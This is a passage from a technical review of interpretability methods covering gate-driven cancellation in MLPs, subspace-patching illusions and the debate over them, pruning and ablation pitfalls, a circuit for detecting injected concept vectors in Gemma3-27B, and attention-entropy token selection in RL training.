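To test whether closed gates cause the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the negative part of the gate function. Removing it abruptly from finished models brought the damping close to zero, but the models stopped working as language models. They therefore trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens, gradually reducing the negative part to zero over the first 131 million and keeping it there for the rest. A matched run started from the same weights and used the same text in the same order, with the gates unchanged. The results below are averages over three pairs of runs.

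| | Before | After training, gates unchanged | After training, negative part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between adjacent writes | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 |
| Damping of the previous write (D) | 0.336 | 0.320 | −0.002 |
| Co-writing (C) | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.082 |
| Loss, in nats | 2.685 | 2.723 | 2.888 |

The cancellation disappeared along with the negative part of the gates, and the model did not rebuild it another way during the remaining training. Llama-3.2-1B, trained the same way but only once, went from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in its matched run.

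Both models became worse at predicting text. Qwen2.5-0.5B's loss was 0.165 nats higher, equivalent to an 18% higher perplexity, although the loss was still falling when training stopped. General damage might weaken the cancellation, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan checked this separately in all ten gated models. When they zeroed the smallest half of the gate values, most of which belonged to closed gates, the damping fell to between 74% and 89% of its original level. They then zeroed open gates at random in the same models, enough to raise the loss by the same amount, and the damping stayed between 98% and 102%.

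These interventions show that the cancellation comes from closed gates in these models, but not that it is useless or unrelated to content. If a model used small negative gate values to reject features, removing those values would also abolish the cancellation and make the predictions worse, as happened here. The evidence against rejection comes from the comparison with random directions.

Experiments on small models leave open whether the negative part is useful. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained models with 51 million parameters from scratch. Without the negative part, the models had about a third of the usual damping, and their loss was practically the same (3.439 compared with 3.441). But none of these models cancelled even with ordinary gates, so they can't show what a model that does cancel gains from it.

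### The selectivity that may remain

The strongest sign of selectivity comes from the Jacobian of the whole layer, including attention. By this measure, the next layer shrank the previous layer's write more than a random direction in all eleven models tested, by 1% to 44%. The difference was largest in TinyLlama-1.1B, where the contraction was 0.273 for the write and 0.190 for a random direction. But the contraction was 0.271 for a write from another token, so most of the extra contraction seems to apply to layer writes in general, perhaps because the neurons are better at reading the kinds of directions that layers use.

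The two kinds of write also differ on the reinforcing side. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 29% of the main directions in the token's own write had clearly positive eigenvalues, compared with 16% for another token's write, and the share was higher for the token's own write in all eleven models. Dam and Gopalakrishnan regard the two patterns as the same signature because both clusters appear in each. But the difference would fit a model that preserves or strengthens what suits the current token, which is the other half of propose-and-reject.

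Averages could hide stronger selectivity for particular features. Between 62% and 78% of the directions in an MLP's Jacobian shrink, and the rest grow. In every gated model, the 5% of directions that shrink most lose at least 77% of their size. Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that they tested directions rather than features with an identified meaning, so they can't rule out that a layer removes particular features in particular contexts.

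A researcher could test this with the number example by finding the directions that represent "thousand" and "million" and adding the same small amount of each at the token "202", first in "1,808,202" and then in "808,202". Under propose-and-reject, the next layer should remove more of "million" in the shorter number and more of "thousand" in the longer one. If the cancellation is only a general contraction, the choice of number should make little difference beyond the overall strength of the leak.

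*Closed Gates Leak* is a single preprint, dated 30 October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its main analysis covers sixteen models with at most eight billion parameters. It does not decompose OLMo 2 or Gemma 2, although Patrawala and colleagues saw the effect in both. In a separate measurement of gpt-oss-20b, the cosine was positive (+0.187) and the previous write was not damped. The leak explains the source of the damping in gated models, but not why some of them still write more along the previous layer's direction and so do not cancel the previous write.

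Patrawala and colleagues had suggested that propose-and-reject might explain a puzzle about sparse autoencoders. In one earlier study, a language model judged more than half of the active features to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text, and some of these might be proposals that the next layer was about to remove. Cancellation caused by a contraction that shrinks relevant and irrelevant features alike does not support that idea.

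They also linked cancellation to steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Effective steering sometimes takes ten times the highest value that the feature normally reaches. General contraction could be part of the reason, because the next MLP will write against most added directions. But even in the model with the strongest contraction, offsetting an average loss of 46% in one layer would take less than twice the original amount. Later layers or something else would have to account for most of the tenfold increase.

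## When the intervention itself misleads: subspace patching

Many of the interpretations so far rested on correlations, and interventions helped show what was wrong with them. But interventions can produce false interpretations too. Changing a value inside a network can put it into a state that no ordinary input produces, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

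### From whole components to single directions

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values with the value it took on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this sentence (the source) and stores the output of one component, such as an MLP layer. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" (the base) and insert the stored output at the same place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

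A whole component usually carries several kinds of information, and researchers often want to replace only one of them. Many suspect that networks represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, along one direction in the space of activations. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they change the base activation h(base) to

h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] × v

After the patch, the base run has the source's amount of v, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

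One way to find the direction v is distributed alignment search (DAS). It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains v until patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. Because training optimizes only the effect of the patch, it can find a direction that the network does not normally use.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

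0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source.

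| Patch | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The component along v is 5/√2 in the source and 1/√2 in the base, so the patch adds 4/√2 × v, which is (2, 2, 0). The inputs differ along v because of the disconnected unit, but the patch also adds 2 to the dormant unit, which has a weight of 2. The output is therefore 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as after patching the third unit.

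A researcher who saw only this output would wrongly conclude that the network represents its input along v. The second unit is never 2 on ordinary inputs, and completely replacing the first two units has no effect.

### The order of names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people and then repeats the name of the one who gives something away. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads, called name movers, use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but the earlier research found no significant contribution from it.

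They used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, so a successful patch makes the model answer "John". They measured success by how much the patch reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. Without a patch, the difference averages about 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John". A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger one makes "John" more likely.

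| Part replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
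| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP's output weight matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. Any direction can therefore be split exactly into a disconnected part, which lies within those dimensions, and a connected part. Patching the connected part alone had less than a third of the effect of patching the learned direction, and replacing the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. As in the three-unit network, most of the effect depended on combining a disconnected part with one that normally varies little.

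In the residual stream, "connected" means the three main name movers can read the direction. Removing the disconnected part made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as a genuine representation of name order.

The MLP direction was not simply overfitted to its training examples, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates. But when the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, its activations still contained a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned mechanism for name order, so a strong effect is not evidence of such a mechanism.

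They also trained directions in GPT2-XL that changed its answers to factual questions, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation made almost no difference.

This may explain why ROME edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, which other researchers had noticed. ROME changes a fact by making a simple correction to one MLP's weights. Makelov and colleagues approximated these edits by interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part, the success score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model gives the new answer a probability of 1. An edit can therefore work by creating a new path to the answer, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

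### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They object mainly that the definition also covers explanations that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, both groups agree that the third unit carries the input. But raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction is disconnected too. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the genuine direction would count as an illusion under that definition.

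The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because its connected part points the same way. The calculation therefore shows that the test can't separate the two directions in this network, not that it rejects the genuine one.

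Their more general argument doesn't depend on this calculation. A network's activations vary with its inputs, and nothing forces that variation to avoid directions that later layers ignore. A faithful representation can therefore have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues add that the three-unit network can be described in more than one way. Measured along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and the third unit, it computes

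x − x + x

In this description, the supposedly misleading direction carries a copy of the input, which the second term cancels. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in such a small network. They doubt that real models work this way, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain two representations that cancel each other. The experiment with random weights partly supports them, because it shows that a direction can have a strong effect in an MLP that has learned nothing.

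Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a null result. In their own study of another language model, Alpaca, the figure was around 85%. They also point out that the logit difference can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves, but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

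That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2's preference was much stronger to begin with. If a logit difference of 3.5 falls by 46.7%, "Mary" goes from 33 times as likely as "John" to about 6.5 times. Wu and colleagues' own results also suggest that a component can matter even if the rate of changed answers is low. When they trained a separate direction in each attention head of layer 8, the rate was 0% for every head, including two that earlier research had identified as carrying the signal. The rate was about 48% for the heads' combined output.

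Their criticism of the factual experiment is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may simply have found a direction that produces "Rome". Training on many facts and testing on others would be more convincing. This objection does not apply to the name experiment, which tested on new sentences.

The two groups agree on the main measurements in GPT-2 Small, where Wu and colleagues obtained about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, close to the original results. The groups disagree about what it means when an intervention activates a path that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure". That is reasonable if the claim is about what the network can be made to do, but such a case doesn't show how the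 network normally produces its answers.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that the harm depends on the claim. They found that three common kinds of intervention produce activations outside the natural range. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Such activations are harmless for many claims if later layers ignore the difference, but they can mislead if they activate hidden paths. It is still an open question how often directions trained on many examples depend on such paths.

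### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the problem without settling what to call it. It compares the effect of a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place, a replacement that needs no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. This holds exactly in the three-unit network, where the parts change the output by +4, −4 and +4, and the whole changes it by 4. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

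In the GPT-2 results, patching the learned direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while replacing the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. So patching even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had more effect than replacing the complete state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective. They trained DAS directions in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. With cross-entropy, the usual objective, the learned direction had a larger effect than this on almost all tasks. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, its effect on a film-review task was three times as large. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the desired answer until the model is nearly certain. When they instead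 trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared.

Inside the networks, DAS with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than whole-state replacement at most of the places tested. It sometimes changed the output where replacing the whole state had no significant effect, though usually only slightly and largely by altering attention. These results undermine the common practice of ranking methods by the size of their effects. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state replacement.

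*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes two precautions against such effects. It selects subspaces by their independence from one another rather than by their effect when patched, and it patches in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Patching in the residual stream is not enough on its own, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found the excesses they report there.

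### Averages that depend on the dataset

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value, commonly its average over a dataset. The result then depends on that dataset. Suppose a component outputs 10 on program code and 0 on ordinary prose (invented numbers). If 90% of the dataset is prose, the average is 1, and ablation changes the output on code by 9. If the dataset is all code, the average is 10, and ablation leaves the output on code unchanged, so the component looks useless even if later layers depend on that 10.

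Averaging the measured effect can also mislead, even when the intervention is sound. A LessWrong post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the Mary and John task when the researchers averaged over all sentences. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first. If removing such a feature lowered the logit difference by 1 in those sentences and by 0 in the others (invented numbers again), the average over an even mixture would be 0.5, which is wrong for both kinds of sentence.

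The other case involved steering a model towards expressing a belief in gun rights. The average effect increased smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction. The post recommends reporting the variation between examples as well as the average. It also warns against trying many ways of dividing the data until one explains the variation.

### Small circuits that get the right answer

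Pruning removes parts of a network until only a small circuit remains that can still do a given task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections, and then pruned them. The remaining circuits often had neurons with recognisable meanings. Drori (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, February 2026) mostly reproduced these results with two-layer models trained on simple stories, but found that the circuits could work differently from the full models.

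In one task, about ten nodes (single entries in the model's internal vectors) were enough to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the full model does the task that way, or does it at all.

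In another task, the model had to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The sentences used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could use either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 of the resulting circuits did well on the original task. Many of them gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched, so they relied on the second name.

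Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuits and the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node's value at the last token indicated the gender of the first name and contributed to the choice of pronoun. In the full model, the same node's value at that token didn't depend on the first name.

A comment on Drori's post suggests that pruning can remove important nodes whose effects cancel. In an invented example, four nodes add +3, +2, −3 and +1 to the score for "him", for a total of 3. Removing the first and third leaves the total at 3, so the remaining two look like a complete explanation. But removing only the first from the full model would lower the score to 0. On a sentence where the third node is inactive, the full model would give 6 and the two-node circuit would still give 3.

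The comment reports similar problems with another method but does not show that cancellation explains Drori's results, and Drori did not measure cancellation. The proposed remedy is to restore some of the removed nodes, chosen either at random or to cause the most damage. In the example, restoring only the third node would lower the circuit's score from 3 to 0 and expose the problem.

Drori tested another explanation. The vector before the final normalisation step is smaller in a pruned model, so normalisation enlarges it more, and a few weak contributions can strongly affect the answer. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits needed many more nodes for the same accuracy. But fixing the scale made the circuits generalise better to names of the same gender in one model and worse in a smaller one, so it did not fully solve the problem.

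Drori also set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average values, because this usually produced much smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method for these problems and draws no conclusion about training with sparse weights.

A circuit can also be wrong if researchers train a simpler network to imitate the original. In a preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) used a network that calculates the absolute value of each input number separately. He trained a sparse substitute to reproduce its outputs on data in which one particular input made up 5% of the examples. The substitute developed a unit for that input, although the original network has no such unit. Penalising differences in how the two networks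 respond to small changes in the input largely removed the unit.

### Components that look idle because of a backup

Interventions can also make an important component look unimportant, because another component may compensate for the change. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found that later components can be inactive in normal operation and take over when an earlier one is removed. GPT-2 Small, for example, has heads called backup name movers, which behave much like the name movers. An unchanged output after a patch therefore doesn't establish that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, states that it does.

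Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for the right name and its backup adds nothing. If a researcher removes the head, the backup adds 2.5, so the score falls by only 0.5. Removing the backup alone changes nothing. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although removing both would lower the score by 3.

Holding the backup at its original output while removing the first head also gives a drop of 3. This measures what the head contributes in normal operation, while the drop of 0.5 measures how much the model loses without it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives redundant circuits as one reason to combine patching with other tests, including ablation and patches of unrelated states. Ablation alone would not show the head's normal contribution here, because removing the head activates the backup.

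## Two interpretations that held up under controls

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how a language model can report that someone has added a vector to its activations. The paper traces this ability to a circuit of "gate" features, which responded to interventions largely as predicted. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a claim about which tokens are useful for training and defend it against the objection that their measure only reflects a token's position. Both interpretations held up under these controls, but each still has alternatives that haven't been tested.

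### Features that block a "yes"

To inject a concept such as bread, the researchers took the residual stream at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average over 100 unrelated words. They added four times this vector at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, it said yes in an average of 38% of trials. It never said yes without an injection, at least while the trial number in the prompt was between 1 and 10. (With "Trial 30", it reliably reported a thought about apples.)

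The researchers then used transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate a model's MLP layers with a large dictionary of features. Each feature writes along one learned direction. As candidate gates, the researchers chose the 200 features whose output most favours "No" over "Yes". Unlike an architectural gate, these features do not multiply another signal.

The top-ranked gate feature, in layer 45, is most active without an injection, and its activity falls whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector. Its activity has a correlation of −0.851 with the size of the injection but only −0.228 with detection, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in detection. These correlations alone would suggest that the feature tracks injection size well but explains little about the model's answers.

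A single transcoder feature cannot produce a fall in both directions, so earlier features must help create the pattern. The researchers call these earlier features evidence carriers. For example, a gate might have an activity of 10 without an injection. If one carrier becomes active when researchers add a vector and another when they subtract it, and each lowers the gate's activity by 2 per unit of injection, then three units in either direction would lower it to 4.

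Gemma3-27B has hundreds of thousands of these carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal transitions in all kinds of text.

### Breaking the circuit at two points

To test the link from carriers to gate, the researchers left the injection in place and reset the carriers to the values they have without an injection. The gate's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially. Resetting features with weak links to the gate left it near its baseline, so the rise is not a general effect of resetting features.

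How the researchers selected features explains part of this contrast. They chose carriers whose removal most raises the gate, so a rise was expected, although its size was informative. They chose the control features for their weak links to the gate. A stricter control would use features that the injection changes just as much but that write in other directions.

The link from gates to answers has better support. The table shows how often the model reported an injection after various changes, on 100 randomly chosen concepts.

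| Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| With injection: gate features reset | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| With injection: the 200 features that most favour "Yes" reset | no meaningful change |
| With injection: 441,000 evidence carriers reset | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| No injection: gate features set to their values under injection | 0% → up to 25.1% |
| No injection: evidence carriers set to their values under injection | 0% → about 10.5% |

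The gates favour "No", so raising them should make "Yes" rarer. But the features that most favour "Yes" came from the same formula and had no measurable effect, so directly favouring an answer, even strongly, is not enough to produce the result. The figure for the carriers is harder to interpret because resetting 441,000 features may undo much of the injection.

In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the gate fell much less under injection. The model also said yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection. The researchers take this as evidence that later training builds the circuit. However, they used transcoders trained on the instruction-tuned model for both versions, so a poor fit could have hidden the pattern in the base model. A test without transcoders also supports their interpretation. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP with its average from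 runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2% in the instruction-tuned model, while no layer stood out in the base model. But the base model's answers did not depend on the injection, so there was no detection for this test to locate.

Two other gate features, one in layer 45 and one in layer 50, gave the same results. Their correlations with injection size were −0.617 and −0.872, and resetting carriers raised both, while the control features again had little effect. These repetitions are not independent, because they use the same model and the same six example concepts, and the gates share some carriers. The texts that most activate the layer 50 gate contain idioms such as "look no further" and "to no avail", so its top examples would not have suggested a role in reporting injections.

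### A general "yes", or a reaction to anything odd

One rival explanation is that injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* found that injections also raise the score for "yes" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The absence of false positives does not rule out this explanation, because false positives are measured on trials without an injection.

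*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* excludes the simplest version, in which concept vectors contain different amounts of a single "yes" direction. In that case, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detects and injected the difference between their vectors. In 23.3% of pairs, both the difference and its opposite triggered detection.

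A less direct bias towards "yes" remains possible, and the gates could cause it. The top gate responds to emphatic uses of "no" in ordinary text, and many kinds of injection weaken it. If it also supports the answer "No" to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, weakening it would make the model more likely to answer "Yes". Researchers could test this by asking such questions during the same injections and recording the same gates.

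Another rival explanation is that the model reacts to anything unusual, whatever its source. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that this explanation and introspection predict the same result in the injection experiment. It proposes a control that makes a matching change to the prompt. A general anomaly detector should flag both changes, while an introspective model should flag only the change to its internal state. The gate experiments did not include this control, so they support a circuit for detecting injections but do not establish that the detection is introspective.

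A trained constant vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, but it made the model worse at a related ability, recognising answers that someone else had written in its place. Its recognition rate fell from 36.3% to 16.1%.

They traced the circuit only in Gemma3-27B, partly because few other models have public transcoders. They tested only behaviour in Qwen3-235B and OLMo-3.1-32B, so it is unknown whether similar gates exist in those families. They also tested the carriers with only six concepts, and the role of attention remains unclear. The injected states are artificial, which matters more for claims about how a model reports its ordinary states than for claims about detecting injections.

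### Attention entropy and position

Li and colleagues study reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A model writes several solutions to each problem and receives a reward based mainly on the final answer. Training then uses that one reward to adjust the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution. They asked whether some tokens provide a more useful training signal than others, and sorted them by attention entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

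H = −Σ a(j) log a(j) / log N

Here a(j) is the share of attention that goes to position j, averaged over the heads in one layer, and N is the number of positions the token can attend to. With four positions, equal shares give an H of 1, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12. Because the shares are averaged over heads, a high H doesn't always mean that individual heads spread their attention. If four heads each put all their attention on a different position, the averaged shares are equal and H is 1, although each head's own entropy is 0.

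Li and colleagues use "anchors" for the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each solution and "explorers" for the 20% with the highest. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different subsets of tokens and measured its accuracy on four mathematics tests, of which AIME was the hardest for the model.

| Tokens used for training | AIME | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 33.70 |
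| Anchors | 5.60 | 31.72 |
| Explorers, all runs | 4.62 | 22.10 |
| Explorers, runs that did not collapse | 12.31 | 35.80 |
| Most uncertain 20% of predictions | 1.84 | 34.35 |

Anchors gave steady training with somewhat lower scores. Explorers were unstable, and five of eight runs collapsed. The other three did well on AIME, so Li and colleagues argue that explorers carry a useful signal that is hard to use alone.

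Position could explain these differences. A later token can attend to more positions, which raises the maximum entropy before normalisation. Dividing by log N removes this effect, but entropy may still vary with position for other reasons. In one solution that Li and colleagues show, entropy is relatively high at the start.

They therefore chose tokens by position instead of entropy, training on only the first 20% or only the last 20% of each solution. With the first 20%, rewards stayed low, responses quickly became shorter, and accuracy remained near zero. The last 20% worked better but stayed far below training on all tokens, and accuracy often declined later. Neither mask came close to training as steadily as the anchors did, which is good evidence that anchors are not simply early or late tokens.

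The masks are weaker evidence about explorers, because training on the first fifth failed in much the same way as most explorer runs. Some explorer runs succeeded and none of the three runs on the first fifth did, but that difference could be due to chance. If each run had the explorers' 3 in 8 chance of success, all three would fail about a quarter of the time.

The masks also select one continuous block, whereas anchors and explorers can lie anywhere in a solution. Training on random tokens, which are also spread out, was steady and gave a slightly higher average score than training on anchors. Steady training therefore does not require low entropy, and a spread-out selection may be enough.

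A closer control would replace each explorer with a random token from about the same place in the solution. This would keep the mix of positions but break the link with entropy. If training on the replacements stayed steady, position could not explain the explorers' collapse. Li and colleagues list a position-matched control of this kind but report no result for it.

### Other explanations for the entropy result

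Attention entropy also did not appear to be a proxy for uncertainty about the next token. The two had a correlation of only −0.19 over 97,995 tokens, and training on the most uncertain predictions gave a different pattern of scores. Selecting tokens by their loss did not reproduce the contrast between anchors and explorers either. The contrast persisted when Li and colleagues averaged the loss differently, which changed the size of the updates by a factor of about five.

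Token type is still a plausible confound. Tokens high in both kinds of entropy include many pieces of formulas, such as "frac" and "sqrt", while tokens low in both include words such as "need" and "because". A model might train less steadily on pieces of formulas regardless of their attention entropy. Li and colleagues also list a control matched by token type but, again, report no result for it.

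### Changing the proposed cause

The gate study provides stronger evidence for its mechanism because the researchers changed the features thought to control detection. If the gates merely accompanied detection, resetting them should not have lowered it from 39.5% to 10.1%. The same reasoning applies to confounds nobody has thought of. Interventions can activate paths the model doesn't normally use, as subspace patching shows, but this is less of a concern here because the researchers reset each gate to a value it takes without an injection, and the reverse change also had a partial effect.

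The position masks rule out one explanation but not the others. Li and colleagues changed which tokens contributed to training but not how widely a given token's attention was spread, so token type and any other property linked to entropy changed too.

Their reweighting experiment has the same limitation. They kept all tokens in training but gradually shifted weight from low-entropy to high-entropy tokens, which raised the average score from 34.39 to 37.15. The method also helped two other Qwen models, so the evidence for it is broader than for the gate circuit. However, the experiment does not show that entropy caused the improvement. Shuffling the weights among tokens of the same type and similar position would test whether the gain depends on entropy. A closer equivalent to the gate experiment would make the same tokens' attention sharper or more diffuse and measure whether their training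 updates became more or less stable.

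## Tests to run before adopting an interpretation

An interpretation of a gate can fail because of a confound, a chance correlation, a fault in training or an intervention that creates its own effect. No single test checks for all four, but researchers can run the quickest tests first, analyzing recorded gate values for an afternoon before retraining the model for a week.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

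The cheapest step needs no computer. Before measuring anything, the researcher writes down the interpretation, its most plausible rivals, and some results on which they disagree. For a gate that seems to open for difficult tokens, the predictions might look like this:

| Explanation | Correlation with surprisal within one token class, at similar positions | Same token, made less expected by its context | Corpus in which connecting words are the hard tokens |
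|---|---|---|---|
| The gate follows surprisal | Positive | Opens further | Still positive |
| The gate follows token class | Near zero | Hardly changes | Reverses |
| The gate follows position | Near zero | Hardly changes | Depends on where the hard tokens fall |

A plot in which gate values rise with surprisal over all tokens is missing from the table because all three explanations can produce it.

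Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a claim specific enough to test, using the example of neurons that respond to one feature. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function is untestable because no result would contradict it. The claim that some should exist if they matter is testable, but finding a few means little unless we know how many to expect by chance. A better version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a competing hypothesis that the network spreads the feature over many neurons, in which case removing the corresponding direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

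The claim that a gate "handles difficult tokens" could be restated as a prediction that a test could disprove. For example, with invented numbers: "Raising a token's surprisal by 4 bits through its context raises the gate value by at least 0.1, and replacing the token with one of another class at the same surprisal changes the value by less than 0.05."

Leavitt and Morcos also recommend being more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels, so a striking heatmap should get more checks than a dull one.

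### All the gate values, then the parts

The next step is to plot a histogram of every gate value, which the researcher has usually recorded already. The histogram shows whether the gate varies at all, whether it is almost always fully open, and where the chosen examples lie in its range. SR-TTT's gate would have failed this test because its value was the same for every token.

Then the researcher splits the effect by layer, position and token class. The covariance formula from the constructed example works for any of these groupings. Splitting by layer can change the description substantially. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports an example in Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. A gate in each channel sets how strongly a token writes into that state. In the smallest model, an average of 19.4%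 of channels opened specifically for the marker at the beginning of a text. But the figure was 76% in the first layer and 0.5% in the median layer, so the average describes hardly any layer.

Every split also creates more comparisons and leaves fewer tokens in each group. It helps to choose the groups before looking at the results.

### Ten thousand correlations

If a researcher compares 512 gates with 20 candidate meanings, such as surprisal, word length and whether the token is part of a name, there are 10,240 correlations to test. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. Even if no gate is related to any of the meanings, about 1% of the correlations will have a p-value below 0.01, which gives about 102 false discoveries.

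Some chance correlations will be large enough to look meaningful. With 200 independent tokens, a chance correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.07 (1/√200), and anything beyond 0.18 in either direction passes the 0.01 significance threshold. The largest of 10,240 will be about 0.27 in magnitude, almost four times the typical size. A paper that showed only this gate would report that the proposed meaning explains 7% of the variance.

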